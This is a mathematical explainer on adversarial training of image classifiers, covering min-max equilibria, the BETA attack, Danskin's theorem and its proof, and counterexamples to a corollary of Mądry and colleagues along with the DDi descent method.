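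The trainer can find such a robust classifier without computing the equilibrium perturbation. For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation is known to be −yε sign(w), so the trainer can substitute it into the loss and minimize the result directly over w. Balcan and colleagues compared this direct method with alternating training on synthetic data with one robust feature, which matched the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 weak non-robust features. Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on unaltered data but 0% robust accuracy, while direct minimization reached 70% on both. On MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, with ε = 64/255, robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 20% for alternating training and about 80% for direct minimization.

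Robust accuracy depends heavily on how completely the trainer refits the classifier in each round. The MNIST experiment used five gradient steps per round. With one step, the two methods had similar robust accuracy, but alternating training's robust accuracy fell by 10 percentage points with two steps and by almost 20 with three. The one-step result is expected because sign(w) stays the same under small changes in w unless a weight is zero, so the first gradient step on frozen examples is the same as a step of direct minimization. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training procedure takes only one gradient step before generating new adversarial examples, so this non-convergence theorem concerns a different algorithm. The theorem is a reason to avoid training for long on outdated adversarial examples.

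### Local solutions and hardness

Researchers have looked for local solutions because global ones are out of reach for neural networks. A local Nash equilibrium (θ*, δ*) only has to satisfy the saddle-point inequalities for θ near θ* and δ near δ*. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* takes this equilibrium as the goal for general min-max problems that are neither convex in the minimizing variable nor concave in the maximizing one.

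This definition ignores the order of moves. Consider g(θ, δ) = −θ² + 4θδ − δ² near (0, 0). The adversary's best reply to θ is δ = 2θ, which makes the robust loss 3θ², so the trainer minimizes it at θ = 0. But if δ is held at 0, the loss is −θ², and the trainer appears to gain by moving θ away from 0. So (0, 0) solves the min-max problem but is not a local Nash equilibrium.

Chi Jin, Praneeth Netrapalli and Michael Jordan proposed a definition that includes such points, the local minimax point, in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019). At a local minimax point, δ* is a local maximum for θ*, and no small change in θ lowers the loss after the adversary responds with its best small adjustment to δ. The allowed size of that adjustment must shrink to zero as the change in θ does. Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, but the example shows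 that some local minimax points are not local Nash equilibria.

Local minimax points need not exist either. For the loss (θ − δ)² on [−1, 1], the global solution is θ = 0, where the loss has two maximizers, δ = −1 and δ = 1. If δ = 1 and θ increases slightly from 0, the loss falls unless the adversary jumps to −1, but the definition of a local minimax point allows the adversary only small adjustments. PGD with random starts is less restricted than this local adversary.

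*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis, 2020) studies how hard it is to compute approximate local Nash equilibria for smooth functions under linear constraints. At such an equilibrium, neither player can gain more than a small tolerance by a short move. If the moves are short enough relative to the tolerance, an equilibrium always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a generally efficient algorithm. The paper also proves that any algorithm that can only query the function's values and gradients needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. The proof relies on constraints that link the two players' choices, whereas the perturbation set in adversarial training does not depend on θ.

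These results are less discouraging for adversarial training than they may seem, because an approximate local equilibrium need not be robust. Suppose the loss is (θ − δ)² and θ = δ = 0.9. The loss is zero, so the trainer cannot lower it, and the adversary gains only 0.0001 by moving δ by 0.01. This pair is an approximate local equilibrium, yet the robust loss at θ = 0.9 is 1.9² = 3.61. A trainer who wants robustness needs to lower the robust loss, which does not require finding an equilibrium. Proofs of convergence rates for min-max training do, however, require further assumptions.

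### Cross-entropy and classification error

The zero-sum form also depends on the trainer and the adversary using the same loss. Users of a classifier care about its errors, but the 0–1 loss, which counts them, has no useful gradient, so both players use cross-entropy instead. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey et al., 2023) argues that this substitution is sound for the trainer but not for the adversary. Cross-entropy is, up to a constant factor, an upper bound on the 0–1 loss, so the trainer limits the number of errors by lowering it, but the adversary can raise it without causing any errors.

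For example, suppose a classifier has four classes and the adversary can reach two altered images. On the first, the true class has probability 0.49 and another class has 0.51, so the classifier is wrong, with a cross-entropy of −ln 0.49, about 0.71. On the second, the true class has probability 0.26 and the other three have 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24. The classifier is right, but the cross-entropy is about 1.35. An adversary who maximizes cross-entropy chooses the second image and misses the error.

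The same thing can happen with a linear classifier. Robey and colleagues use one that takes a two-dimensional input and gives three classes the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), the true class is the first, and the perturbation may have a Euclidean length of at most 0.8. Cross-entropy is largest at (0, −0.2), where it is about 0.97. The scores there are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier is still correct. At about (0.57, −0.43), also within the allowed distance, the scores are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only about 0.92. With two classes, a correctly classified point can't have a higher cross-entropy than a misclassified one, because cross-entropy increases whenever the score of the wrong class rises relative to that of the true class.

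Robey and colleagues therefore give the players different objectives. For each wrong class j, their adversary looks for the perturbation that maximizes the score of j minus the score of the true class. It then keeps the perturbation with the largest difference over all wrong classes. They call this attack BETA, for "best targeted attack". If the largest difference is positive, the model misclassifies the perturbed image. If the exact maximum is negative, no allowed perturbation causes an error. The trainer minimizes cross-entropy at the chosen perturbation. This is a bilevel problem, in which the solution of one optimization problem enters another with a different objective. BETA's guarantee assumes exact maximization, which a few gradient steps on a neural network do not provide.

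The table gives test accuracies, in percent, for ResNet-18 networks that Robey and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. In each cell, the first number is for the version of the network that did best on held-out validation data, and the second is for the network at the end of training. MART is a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified examples differently, and APGD is PGD with an adaptive step size.

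| Training method | Unaltered images | 40-step PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7 / 83.2 | 45.9 / 39.5 | 44.4 / 42.6 |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8 / 77.2 | 48.4 / 41.6 | 45.0 / 42.9 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4 / 85.3 | 45.2 / 45.0 | 44.3 / 44.1 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1 / 81.7 | 49.2 / 48.7 | 45.3 / 45.3 |

At their best checkpoints, networks trained with BETA and with ten-step PGD are about equally robust. With further training, PGD networks often show robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first reduction in the learning rate and then declines. BETA nearly eliminates this decline. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting results from letting the adversary maximize cross-entropy.

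The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. BETA runs a separate search for each wrong class, nine on CIFAR-10, so the two training methods differ in computation as well as in the adversary's objective. The size of the decline is also uncertain. The PGD-trained network's accuracy falls by 6.5 points when measured with 40-step PGD but by only 1.7 with APGD. Its final version is more accurate under APGD than under PGD, although APGD is usually the stronger attack.

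BETA performs well as a way to test networks. Robey and colleagues compared 30 steps of BETA with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, on nine highly ranked robust networks. Their estimates of robust accuracy differed by at most 0.17 percentage points, and BETA was about five times faster on average. However, a targeted version of APGD with the same number of steps gave an estimate equal to or slightly lower than BETA's for every network, so these results do not show an advantage over existing targeted attacks.

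Robey and colleagues also claim that using cross-entropy for both players removes all guarantees of robustness. This is too strong, because if the robust cross-entropy on an example is below ln 2, no allowed perturbation of that example causes an error. The share of examples on which some perturbation causes an error is therefore at most ρ(θ)/ln 2. The objection does apply to examples whose robust loss lies between ln 2 and the logarithm of the number of classes. For these, the image that maximizes cross-entropy can be classified correctly even though another image in the perturbation set is misclassified.

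With exact searches, the BETA objective also gives an upper bound on the robust error rate that is never looser than the one from adversarial training, because cross-entropy at the BETA perturbation cannot exceed its maximum. But the BETA objective is harder to differentiate. Suppose that, for some θ, two perturbations tie for the largest score difference. One gives the three classes probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the other gives 0.5, 0.5 and almost 0, with the true class listed first in both cases. The score difference is zero in both, but the cross-entropy is 0.92 for the first and 0.69 for the second. A tiny change in θ can break the tie either way, so the BETA objective can jump. The robust loss φ has no such jumps when g is continuous and S is compact, because it is the maximum of the same function that the trainer minimizes. Danskin's theorem concerns maxima of this kind and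 does not cover the BETA objective when there are more than two classes.

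## What does Danskin's theorem say, and why is it true?

Danskin's theorem gives the rate at which a maximum changes with a parameter. For the robust loss φ, we find a maximizer δ at the current θ, hold it fixed, and differentiate g with respect to θ alone. If several maximizers tie, we compute the rate of change for each and take the largest. The trainer can therefore hold the perturbation fixed after the attack if the attack has found the only maximizer and the loss is smooth enough.

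### A problem in missile defence

John Danskin, of the Center for Naval Analyses in Arlington, came to the theorem through military planning. He recalled in *The Theory of Max-Min and its Application to Weapons Allocation Problems* (1967) that he had first met a problem of this type at the RAND Corporation about 1951. One side distributes anti-missile defences among its cities. The other side observes the distribution and then allocates its missiles. If F(x, y) is the total value of the cities after the attack, with x the defence and y the attack, the defender's problem is to

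maximize over x the minimum over y of F(x, y)

Danskin thought max-min problems were fundamental to choosing large weapons systems like Minuteman and Polaris, which no country could conceal from an opponent. His 1966 paper gives the example of defence installations that must stand "in concrete" long before a battle. He wrote that these problems "are not games in the usual sense", because the second player acts with full knowledge of the first player's choice. The trainer of a classifier is in the defender's position, and replacing F by −F turns the max-min problem into a min-max problem.

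A small example shows why ordinary derivatives are not enough. Suppose there are two cities, each worth 1, and the attacker has one missile. The defender has one unit of defence and gives x of it to the first city and 1 − x to the second. A city under attack survives with probability equal to its defence, so an attack on the first city leaves an average value of 1 + x, and an attack on the second leaves 2 − x. The attacker picks the smaller, so as x increases, the remaining value rises at rate 1 until x = 1/2 and then falls at rate 1. The best defence is x = 1/2, where the value has no derivative. Danskin wrote that he needed "a new kind of derivative" for his theory, and his book has a chapter on the directional derivative.

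### The theorem

The theorem has four conditions.

- S is compact.
- For every θ, g is continuous in δ.
- For every δ, g is differentiable in θ.
- The gradient ∇θg(θ, δ) is jointly continuous, so a small change in θ and δ together changes it only slightly.

Under these conditions, three conclusions hold at every θ.

1. φ is locally Lipschitz. This means that around θ there are a ball and a constant K such that φ(θ′) and φ(θ″) differ by at most K‖θ′ − θ″‖ for any two points θ′ and θ″ in the ball.
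2. φ has a directional derivative in every direction h, and

   φ′(θ; h) = max over all maximizers δ at θ of h · ∇θg(θ, δ)

3. If there is only one maximizer δ*, φ is differentiable at θ and ∇φ(θ) = ∇θg(θ, δ*).

Yu (2012), in *The Differentiability of the Upper Envelop*, weakens the second condition to upper semicontinuity in δ. Some condition of this kind is necessary because the gradient conditions do not guarantee that a maximizer exists. For example, let S be the interval [0, 1] and, for every θ, let g equal δ when δ < 1 and 0 when δ = 1. The θ-gradient is zero everywhere, hence continuous, but no δ attains g's least upper bound, which is 1.

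A classifier with smooth activation functions and the cross-entropy loss meets all four conditions. The allowed perturbations of an image form a compact set. A network with ReLU activations violates the third condition, so analyzing it requires Frank Clarke's later generalization of the gradient.

These conclusions also hold for a finite training set. The robust risk ρ is the average of the examples' robust losses, so its directional derivative is the average of theirs. If every example has a unique maximizer, ∇ρ(θ) is the average of the gradients ∇θL(θ, x + δ*, y). A training step on the whole set computes this average if the attack finds the exact maximizers.

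### The proof

*First- and Second-Order Directional Derivatives of a Max-Type Function* (Kawasaki, 1997) gives a short proof of the formula in the second conclusion. The proof bounds the rate of change of φ from below using one maximizer at θ, and from above using the maximizers at nearby points. The Lipschitz property comes first here because the upper bound uses it.

Take a closed ball around θ. The pairs (θ′, δ) with θ′ in the ball and δ in S form a compact set. The length of ∇θg is continuous on this set, so it has a largest value K. For any fixed δ, g therefore changes by at most K‖θ′ − θ″‖ between two points of the ball. If δ′ is a maximizer at θ′, then

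φ(θ′) = g(θ′, δ′) ≤ g(θ″, δ′) + K‖θ′ − θ″‖ ≤ φ(θ″) + K‖θ′ − θ″‖

Swapping θ′ and θ″ gives the same bound in the other direction. If S is not compact, there may be no such K. For example, if g = θδ and δ can be any real number, φ is infinite everywhere except at θ = 0.

For the lower bound, fix a direction h and a maximizer δ* at θ. At θ + th the adversary may have a better choice than δ*, but δ* is still in S, so φ(θ + th) ≥ g(θ + th, δ*). At θ itself, φ(θ) = g(θ, δ*). Subtracting and dividing by t > 0 gives

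[φ(θ + th) − φ(θ)] / t ≥ [g(θ + th, δ*) − g(θ, δ*)] / t

As t shrinks to 0, the right side tends to h · ∇θg(θ, δ*). The same argument works for every maximizer, so in the limit the left side is at least the largest of these values. This half of the proof needs only that g is differentiable in θ and that an exact maximizer exists. If g(θ, δ*) fell short of φ(θ) by a fixed gap, we would have to subtract the gap divided by t from the right side, and the bound would become useless as t shrinks.

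For the upper bound, choose step sizes t₁, t₂, … that shrink to 0 and along which the left side approaches its largest possible limit. Let δₙ be a maximizer at θ + tₙh. The adversary could also have used δₙ at θ, so φ(θ) ≥ g(θ, δₙ). Hence

[φ(θ + tₙh) − φ(θ)] / tₙ ≤ [g(θ + tₙh, δₙ) − g(θ, δₙ)] / tₙ = h · ∇θg(θ + sₙh, δₙ)

for some sₙ between 0 and tₙ. The equality is the mean value theorem. Because S is compact, some subsequence of the δₙ converges to a point δ̂ in S. Along that subsequence, the joint continuity of the gradient makes the right side tend to h · ∇θg(θ, δ̂).

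We still have to check that δ̂ is a maximizer at θ. The gradient is bounded by K, so g(θ, δₙ) is at least φ(θ + tₙh) − Ktₙ‖h‖, which tends to φ(θ) because φ is continuous. Since g is continuous in δ, we get g(θ, δ̂) = φ(θ). The largest possible limit is therefore no greater than the maximum in the formula, and by the lower bound no limit can be smaller, which proves the second conclusion.

The upper bound can fail if S isn't compact. For example, let S be the set of whole numbers 0, 1, 2, …, with g(θ, 0) = 0 and g(θ, k) = θ − 1/k for k ≥ 1. At θ = 0 the only maximizer is δ = 0, where the gradient is 0, so the formula gives φ a slope of 0. But for θ > 0 the least upper bound of g over S is θ, so φ has slope 1 to the right of 0. As θ shrinks to 0, the perturbations that produce this slope have ever larger k and don't converge to anything in S. Yu also proves a version without compactness, in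 which the formula includes sequences of perturbations whose losses approach φ(θ). This version requires the difference quotients of g to converge at the same speed for all δ, and it gives the correct slope of 1 in this example.

Joint continuity of the gradient is just as necessary. Let S be the interval [0, 1] and let

g(θ, δ) = θ²δ / (θ² + δ²), with g(0, 0) = 0

At θ = 0, g is 0 for every δ, so every δ is a maximizer, and the θ-gradient is 0 at each of them. The formula again gives φ a slope of 0 there. But for small nonzero θ, the maximizer is δ = |θ| and φ(θ) = |θ|/2, which rises at rate 1/2 in both directions from 0. Here S is compact and g is continuous, but the θ-gradient is discontinuous at (0, 0). It is 0 wherever θ = 0 and 1/2 wherever θ = δ > 0, however close those points are to (0, 0).

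The third conclusion follows from the first two. With a single maximizer, the formula reduces to φ′(θ; h) = h · ∇θg(θ, δ*), which is linear in h. A locally Lipschitz function of finitely many variables is differentiable wherever its directional derivatives are linear in h. φ is also differentiable at a θ with several maximizers if g has the same θ-gradient at all of them. For example, if g = θδ² with δ in [−1, 1] and θ > 0, both −1 and 1 are maximizers, but the gradient is 1 at each, and φ(θ) = θ is differentiable.

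### A maximizer that moves

A better test than the one-parameter classifier, whose maximizer stays put while θ is positive, is

g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −1 and 1

The derivative of g in δ is θ − δ, so the loss rises with δ until δ reaches θ. The maximizer is δ* = θ when θ lies between −1 and 1. For larger θ, the adversary reaches the end of the interval first and δ* = 1. Substituting these values gives

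φ(θ) = θ²/2 for |θ| ≤ 1, and φ(θ) = θ − 1/2 for θ > 1

With δ held fixed, the derivative of g with respect to θ is δ, so by the theorem the slope of φ should equal the maximizer, which is θ when θ < 1 and 1 when θ > 1. Differentiating φ directly gives the same slopes. At θ = 1, both formulas for φ give the value 1/2 and the slope 1, so φ is differentiable there. The maximizer is not differentiable at that point, because its slope is 1 on the left and 0 on the right.

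Freezing the perturbation causes an error over a step of finite length, but the error shrinks faster than the step. At θ = 0.6, the maximizer is 0.6 and φ is 0.18. If θ moves to 0.7, the loss at the frozen perturbation rises by 0.06, while φ rises by 0.065. If θ moves to 0.61 instead, the loss at the frozen perturbation rises by 0.006, while φ rises by 0.00605. Making the step one tenth as long reduces the error to one hundredth, from 0.005 to 0.00005, so the error contributes nothing to the first derivative.

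It does contribute to the second derivative. For a fixed δ, g is linear in θ, so its second derivative is zero, yet φ has a second derivative of 1 for θ between −1 and 1. Kawasaki illustrates this gap using 2g, with δ between 0 and 1, and derives a correction term for it. A training method that uses second derivatives therefore cannot treat the perturbation as a constant, even when the theorem allows a first-order method to do so.

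### The envelope theorem

The lines θδ − δ²/2, one for each value of δ, are the tangents of φ, and φ is their upper envelope. Economists call the corresponding result the envelope theorem. When a parameter of an optimization problem changes, the derivative of the best attainable value equals the derivative with the choice held fixed at its optimum. For example, a firm that sells δ units at price θ and has production costs of δ²/2 makes a profit of θδ − δ²/2. If the price rises by a cent, the firm gains a cent on every unit it already sells. It may also change its output, but it had already chosen the most profitable quantity, so a small adjustment adds almost nothing to its profit.

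The usual derivation starts from the chain rule, which gives the gradient of φ a second term, Jᵀ∇δg(θ, δ*), where J describes how the maximizer δ* changes with θ. Propoi (1977), in *On the Theory of Max-Min*, considers each position δ* can occupy in its set and shows why this term is zero in each case.

- Inside S, the loss has a peak at δ*, so ∇δg is zero. In the example, this happens when |θ| < 1.
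- On a smooth part of the boundary, ∇δg may be nonzero, but it is at right angles to the boundary, while the maximizer moves along it. For example, suppose θ and δ are points in the plane, g = θ · δ, and S is the disc of radius 1. The maximizer is the point of the circle in the direction of θ. As θ turns, the maximizer moves around the circle, always at right angles to ∇δg = θ.
- At a corner, the maximizer may not move at all, so J is zero. The end of the interval plays this role in the example when θ > 1.

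This derivation assumes that the maximizer is a differentiable function of θ, but the proof of Danskin's theorem does not. The lower bound in that proof also gives a version of the envelope theorem that needs no assumption about S. If φ is differentiable at θ, applying the bound to both h and −h shows that ∇φ(θ) equals ∇θg(θ, δ*) at every maximizer δ*. A locally Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere, so for smooth losses, at almost every θ, the gradient at any exact maximizer is the gradient of the robust loss. Huang and colleagues claimed this in 2015.

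Yu also presents an integral form due to the economists Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal. Under the conditions of Danskin's theorem, it reads as follows for a move from θ to θ + h:

φ(θ + h) − φ(θ) = ∫ h · ∇θg(θ + sh, δₛ) ds, with s running from 0 to 1

Here δₛ is any maximizer at θ + sh. For example, let g = θδ with δ in [−1, 1], so that φ(θ) = |θ|. If θ moves from −1 to 2, the maximizer is −1 for the first unit of the path and 1 for the remaining two, so the integral is −1 + 2 = 1, which matches the rise in robust loss from 1 to 2. At θ = 0 every perturbation is a maximizer, but the choice at a single point does not affect the integral.

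### What the theorem does not require

Unlike Sion's minimax theorem, Danskin's theorem does not require g to be concave in δ or S to be convex, so it applies to (θ − δ)² on [−1, 1], which has no saddle point. For θ between 0 and 1, the maximizer is δ = −1 and the θ-gradient there is 2(θ + 1), the slope of φ(θ) = (1 + θ)². At θ = 0, the maximizers −1 and 1 give gradients 2 and −2, so the formula gives φ′(0; h) = 2|h|, and φ rises at rate 2 in both directions.

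Propoi uses the same function to show that the adversary's best reply must jump. Any continuous rule that assigns a δ in [−1, 1] to each θ in [−1, 1] must give δ = θ somewhere. The loss there is 0, but φ is never below 1, so δ = θ is not the best reply. The theorem still gives the correct rate of change of φ on both sides of the jump and at the jump.

S can also consist of separate pieces or isolated points. Danskin's chapter *The directional derivative* (1967) allows S to be any compact topological space, although the book's applications use closed and bounded sets in Euclidean space. Yu shows that if S is a finite list, such as twenty rotations of an image, the formula needs only the directional derivatives of g for each item on the list.

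However, S must not depend on θ. Suppose that g = δ and the adversary can choose any δ from 0 to θ. Then φ(θ) = θ, which has derivative 1, even though the gradient of g with respect to θ is zero. Standard adversarial training avoids this problem because it fixes the perturbation set around each image before training starts.

### Losses that are convex in θ

When g is convex in θ, the gradients at the maximizers have a further meaning. A vector v is a subgradient of a convex function f at θ if

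f(θ′) ≥ f(θ) + v · (θ′ − θ) for every θ′

In other words, v is the slope of a linear function that touches f at θ and never rises above it. The set of all subgradients at θ is the subdifferential, ∂f(θ). It contains only the gradient where f is differentiable, and more than one subgradient at a kink. For example, the subdifferential of |θ| at 0 is the interval from −1 to 1.

Dimitri Bertsekas proved a convex version of Danskin's theorem in his 1971 doctoral thesis. If the four conditions hold and g is convex in θ for every δ, then φ is convex, and ∂φ(θ) is the convex hull of the gradients ∇θg(θ, δ) at all maximizers δ. The convex hull of a set of vectors is the set of all their weighted averages.

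One half of this is easy. If δ* is a maximizer at θ, then for every θ′

φ(θ′) ≥ g(θ′, δ*) ≥ g(θ, δ*) + ∇θg(θ, δ*) · (θ′ − θ) = φ(θ) + ∇θg(θ, δ*) · (θ′ − θ)

So the gradient at any maximizer is a subgradient of φ, and weighted averages of subgradients are also subgradients. Conversely, suppose that v lies outside the convex hull of these gradients. The hull is compact, so some direction h separates v from it, meaning that h · v is larger than h · ∇θg(θ, δ) for every maximizer δ. By Danskin's formula, h · v is then larger than φ′(θ; h). But the inner product of h with any subgradient is at most φ′(θ; h), so v is not a subgradient.

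For example, the one-parameter classifier's loss on the input x = 1 with label +1 is g(θ, δ) = ln(1 + e^(−θ(1 + δ))), which is convex in θ, and δ lies between −0.25 and 0.25. At θ = 0, the classifier gives both labels a probability of one half whatever the input is, so every δ is a maximizer. The gradient of g with respect to θ is then −(1 + δ)/2, which ranges from −0.625 to −0.375, and this interval is the subdifferential of φ at 0. Calculating the slopes of φ directly gives the same endpoints. For θ > 0 the maximizer is −0.25, so the slope just to the right of 0 is −0.375. For θ < 0 the maximizer is 0.25, so the slope just to the left is −0.625.

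Convexity also makes some of the smoothness conditions unnecessary. Bertsekas's general version does not require g to be differentiable in θ, and takes the convex hull of the subdifferentials at the maximizers instead, so it covers a linear classifier with the hinge loss, which has a kink where the margin equals 1. Neither convex version applies to neural networks, whose loss is generally not convex in their parameters.

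### Finding the maximizer

The theorem gives the derivative of φ once we have the maximizers, but not a way to find them. Propoi pointed out in 1977 that most methods for max-min problems updated only the outer variable and had to solve the inner problem globally at every iteration, which generally takes a lot of computation. He proposed methods that improve the outer and inner variables together. An attack on a neural network may stop at a local maximum of the loss, which may not be the global maximum that the theorem requires.

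Even an exact search may not be enough, because it returns only one maximizer, while the formula takes a maximum over all of them. If the loss has different gradients at other maximizers, φ may rise in a direction that lowers the loss at the chosen perturbation.

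## Does the gradient at a worst-case example always point downhill?

Mądry and colleagues claimed that it does, as long as the gradient is not zero. They state Danskin's theorem correctly in an appendix and then draw this conclusion from it as Corollary A.2:

If δ̄ maximizes g(θ, δ) over S and ∇θg(θ, δ̄) is not zero, then −∇θg(θ, δ̄) is a descent direction of φ at θ.

The corollary would justify the training step, which uses the gradient at whichever perturbation the attack returns. The corollary is true when δ̄ is the only maximizer, but it can fail when there are several.

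### The gap in the proof

Let v̄ be the gradient ∇θg(θ, δ̄). The proof applies Danskin's formula in the direction h = v̄:

φ′(θ; v̄) = max over all maximizers δ of v̄ · ∇θg(θ, δ) ≥ v̄ · v̄ = ‖v̄‖² > 0

The first inequality holds because δ̄ is one of the maximizers. From this, Mądry and colleagues conclude that the gradient "gives a descent direction". But the calculation only shows that φ rises along +v̄, while the training step goes along −v̄. If φ is differentiable, it must fall along −v̄, because reversing the direction reverses the sign of the derivative. But at a kink, φ may rise in both directions, as |θ| does at 0.

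Applying the formula in the direction of the training step gives

φ′(θ; −v̄) = −( min over all maximizers δ of v̄ · ∇θg(θ, δ) )

The proof bounds the maximum inner product between v̄ and the gradients at the maximizers, but it needs to bound the minimum. This inner product is ‖v̄‖² at δ̄ and may be smaller or even negative at another maximizer. The derivative along −v̄ is negative exactly when the inner product is positive at every maximizer. If the gradient at even one maximizer makes an angle of more than 90° with v̄, the robust loss rises as soon as θ starts to move along −v̄.

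A short training step lowers the loss at δ̄, but the adversary chooses its perturbation after the step. It can switch to one that had the same loss as δ̄ before the step and has a higher loss than δ̄ afterward.

Later papers differ in how strongly they state the theorem. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the gradient of the maximum equals the gradient at the maximizer, without requiring the maximizer to be unique. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) correctly makes the weaker claim that if the loss is convex in the parameters, the gradient at any maximizer is a subgradient of the robust loss. A step against a subgradient can still raise the function. For example, 1 is a subgradient of |θ| at 0, but stepping from 0 in the negative direction increases |θ|.

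### When both variables minimize

The same argument is valid if the inner problem is a minimization. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) studies an attacker who subtly changes both a network and its input so that the network gives a chosen wrong answer. The attacker chooses both changes to minimize the same objective, so this is a min-min problem. The paper applies the argument from Danskin's theorem to it in an appendix.

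To see why it works there, let ψ(θ) be the minimum of g(θ, δ) over δ, and let δ̄ now be a minimizer with gradient v̄. For a small enough step size η > 0,

ψ(θ − ηv̄) ≤ g(θ − ηv̄, δ̄) < g(θ, δ̄) = ψ(θ)

The first inequality holds because no choice of δ can give a value below the minimum. The second holds because −v̄ is a descent direction for g with δ̄ held fixed. The argument still holds when perturbations tie, because switching to another one can only lower the value further.

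For a maximum, the first inequality is reversed, so φ(θ − ηv̄) ≥ g(θ − ηv̄, δ̄). Lowering the loss at δ̄ therefore lowers only a lower bound on the new robust loss.

### A counterexample in one line

In his lectures, Cevher marks Corollary A.2 as "proven wrong!" and gives a counterexample with g(θ, δ) = θδ and δ between −1 and 1. The robust loss is |θ|, and every δ maximizes g at θ = 0. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1, and the corollary implies that −1 is a descent direction. But moving θ from 0 to −0.1 raises the robust loss from 0 to 0.1.

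This disproves the corollary, although no step could have lowered |θ| because θ = 0 is already its minimum. The corollary can also fail when θ is not a minimum, as a linear classifier with two features shows.

### A counterexample with a linear classifier

Suppose the loss is logistic, the input is x = (1.5, 0.1) with label +1, and an adversary may change each feature by up to ε = 1. The current weights are w = (1, 0). The adversary maximizes the loss by lowering the first feature by 1, which reduces the margin from 1.5 to 0.5 and gives a robust loss of ln(1 + e^(−0.5)), about 0.474. The classifier ignores the second feature, so every perturbation (−1, δ₂) with δ₂ between −1 and 1 is an exact maximizer.

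These maximizers have the same loss but different gradients with respect to w. The gradient at each one is −0.378 times the altered input, where 0.378 is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong label. For the maximizer (−1, 1), the altered input is (0.5, 1.1), so the negative gradient is about (0.189, 0.415). A step with learning rate 0.5 moves the weights to about (1.094, 0.208).

With the perturbation held fixed, the step lowers the loss from 0.474 to 0.379. But it also makes the classifier's weight on the second feature positive, so the adversary now changes that feature by −1 instead of +1. The robust loss is then 0.529, higher than before the step.

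The table compares four of the maximizers. The rate of change is the directional derivative of the robust loss along the negative gradient, and the last column gives the robust loss after a step with learning rate 0.5.

| Maximizer | Altered input | Rate of change | Robust loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | (0.5, 1.1) | +0.105 | 0.529 |
| (−1, 0) | (0.5, 0.1) | −0.023 | 0.463 |
| (−1, −0.1) | (0.5, 0) | −0.036 | 0.457 |
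| (−1, −1) | (0.5, −0.9) | +0.105 | 0.529 |

So some maximizers provide a descent direction, but neither corner of the box does. A smaller learning rate would not help at the corners. The robust loss is convex in w here, so once it starts to rise along a line, it keeps rising.

PGD cannot select a maximizer that gives a descent direction in this example, because the loss does not depend on δ₂ and the sign step leaves δ₂ at its random starting value. The negative gradient is a descent direction only if that value lies between about −0.33 and 0.18, which covers a quarter of the interval from −1 to 1. The other three quarters of random starts lead to an exact maximizer where moving along the negative gradient raises the robust loss.

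### Combining several gradients

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to Corollary A.2 in which a gradient descent step computed at an optimal adversarial example increases the robust loss at any learning rate. The paper also proposes a replacement for the usual training step, called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi).

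The idea is to find the direction along which the robust loss falls fastest. Let C be the convex hull of the gradients at all maximizers. By Danskin's formula, φ′(θ; h) is the largest inner product of h with any vector in C. (Adding the weighted averages to the set doesn't change this maximum, because an average can't exceed the largest value being averaged.) The direction of steepest descent therefore solves

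minimize over ‖h‖ ≤ 1 the maximum over v in C of h · v

The inner product is linear in h and in v, and both sets are convex and compact, so by Sion's theorem we can exchange the minimum and the maximum. For a fixed v, the minimizing h points opposite to v and gives −‖v‖. The maximum of −‖v‖ over C is attained at v*, the shortest vector in C. If v* is not zero, the steepest descent direction is −v*/‖v*‖, and the robust loss falls at rate ‖v*‖ along it. If v* is zero, the robust loss has no negative directional derivative at θ, as with |θ| at 0, where C is the interval from −1 to 1.

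For the linear classifier, C is the line segment between the gradients at the corners (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Weighting these gradients by 0.45 and 0.55 cancels their second entries and gives about (−0.189, 0), the shortest vector in C. This is also the gradient at (−1, −0.1), the best of the four maximizers in the table. DDi can therefore find the steepest descent direction from the two corners, even though neither corner's gradient gives a descent direction on its own.

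A network may have infinitely many maximizers, so in practice DDi uses a finite number M of adversarial examples per input. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes one step as follows.

1. Run the attack M times on each input in the batch, from different starting points.
2. Compute M gradients, each averaged over the batch with one of the M adversarial examples for every input.
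3. Find nonnegative weights that sum to 1 and make the weighted sum of these gradients as short as possible.
4. Divide the resulting vector by its length and take a step in the opposite direction.

Step 3 is a small problem to solve because it depends only on the inner products between the M gradients. The attacks take most of the computation. With M = 10 and a seven-step attack, each update takes 80 gradient computations, compared with 8 for ordinary PGD training. The trainer must also store ten gradients, each as large as the network.

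The M examples may still miss a maximizer needed to find a descent direction. If the attack on the linear classifier returned only (−1, 1) and (−1, 0.5), the shortest combination of their gradients would be the gradient at (−1, 0.5), and a step against it would raise the robust loss. Such misses are harder to avoid with batches, because each input can have its own ties. If each of 128 images has two maximizers, the average loss over the batch has 2^128 maximizers, one for each way of choosing a maximizer for every image, and DDi uses only M of them.

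### DDi on images

Latorre and colleagues compared DDi with PGD training on a small synthetic problem and reported that DDi produced better directions. They also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using smooth activation functions and no batch normalization to stay within the conditions of the theory. In these runs, robust accuracy rose more steeply early in training with DDi than with PGD, and training was more stable.

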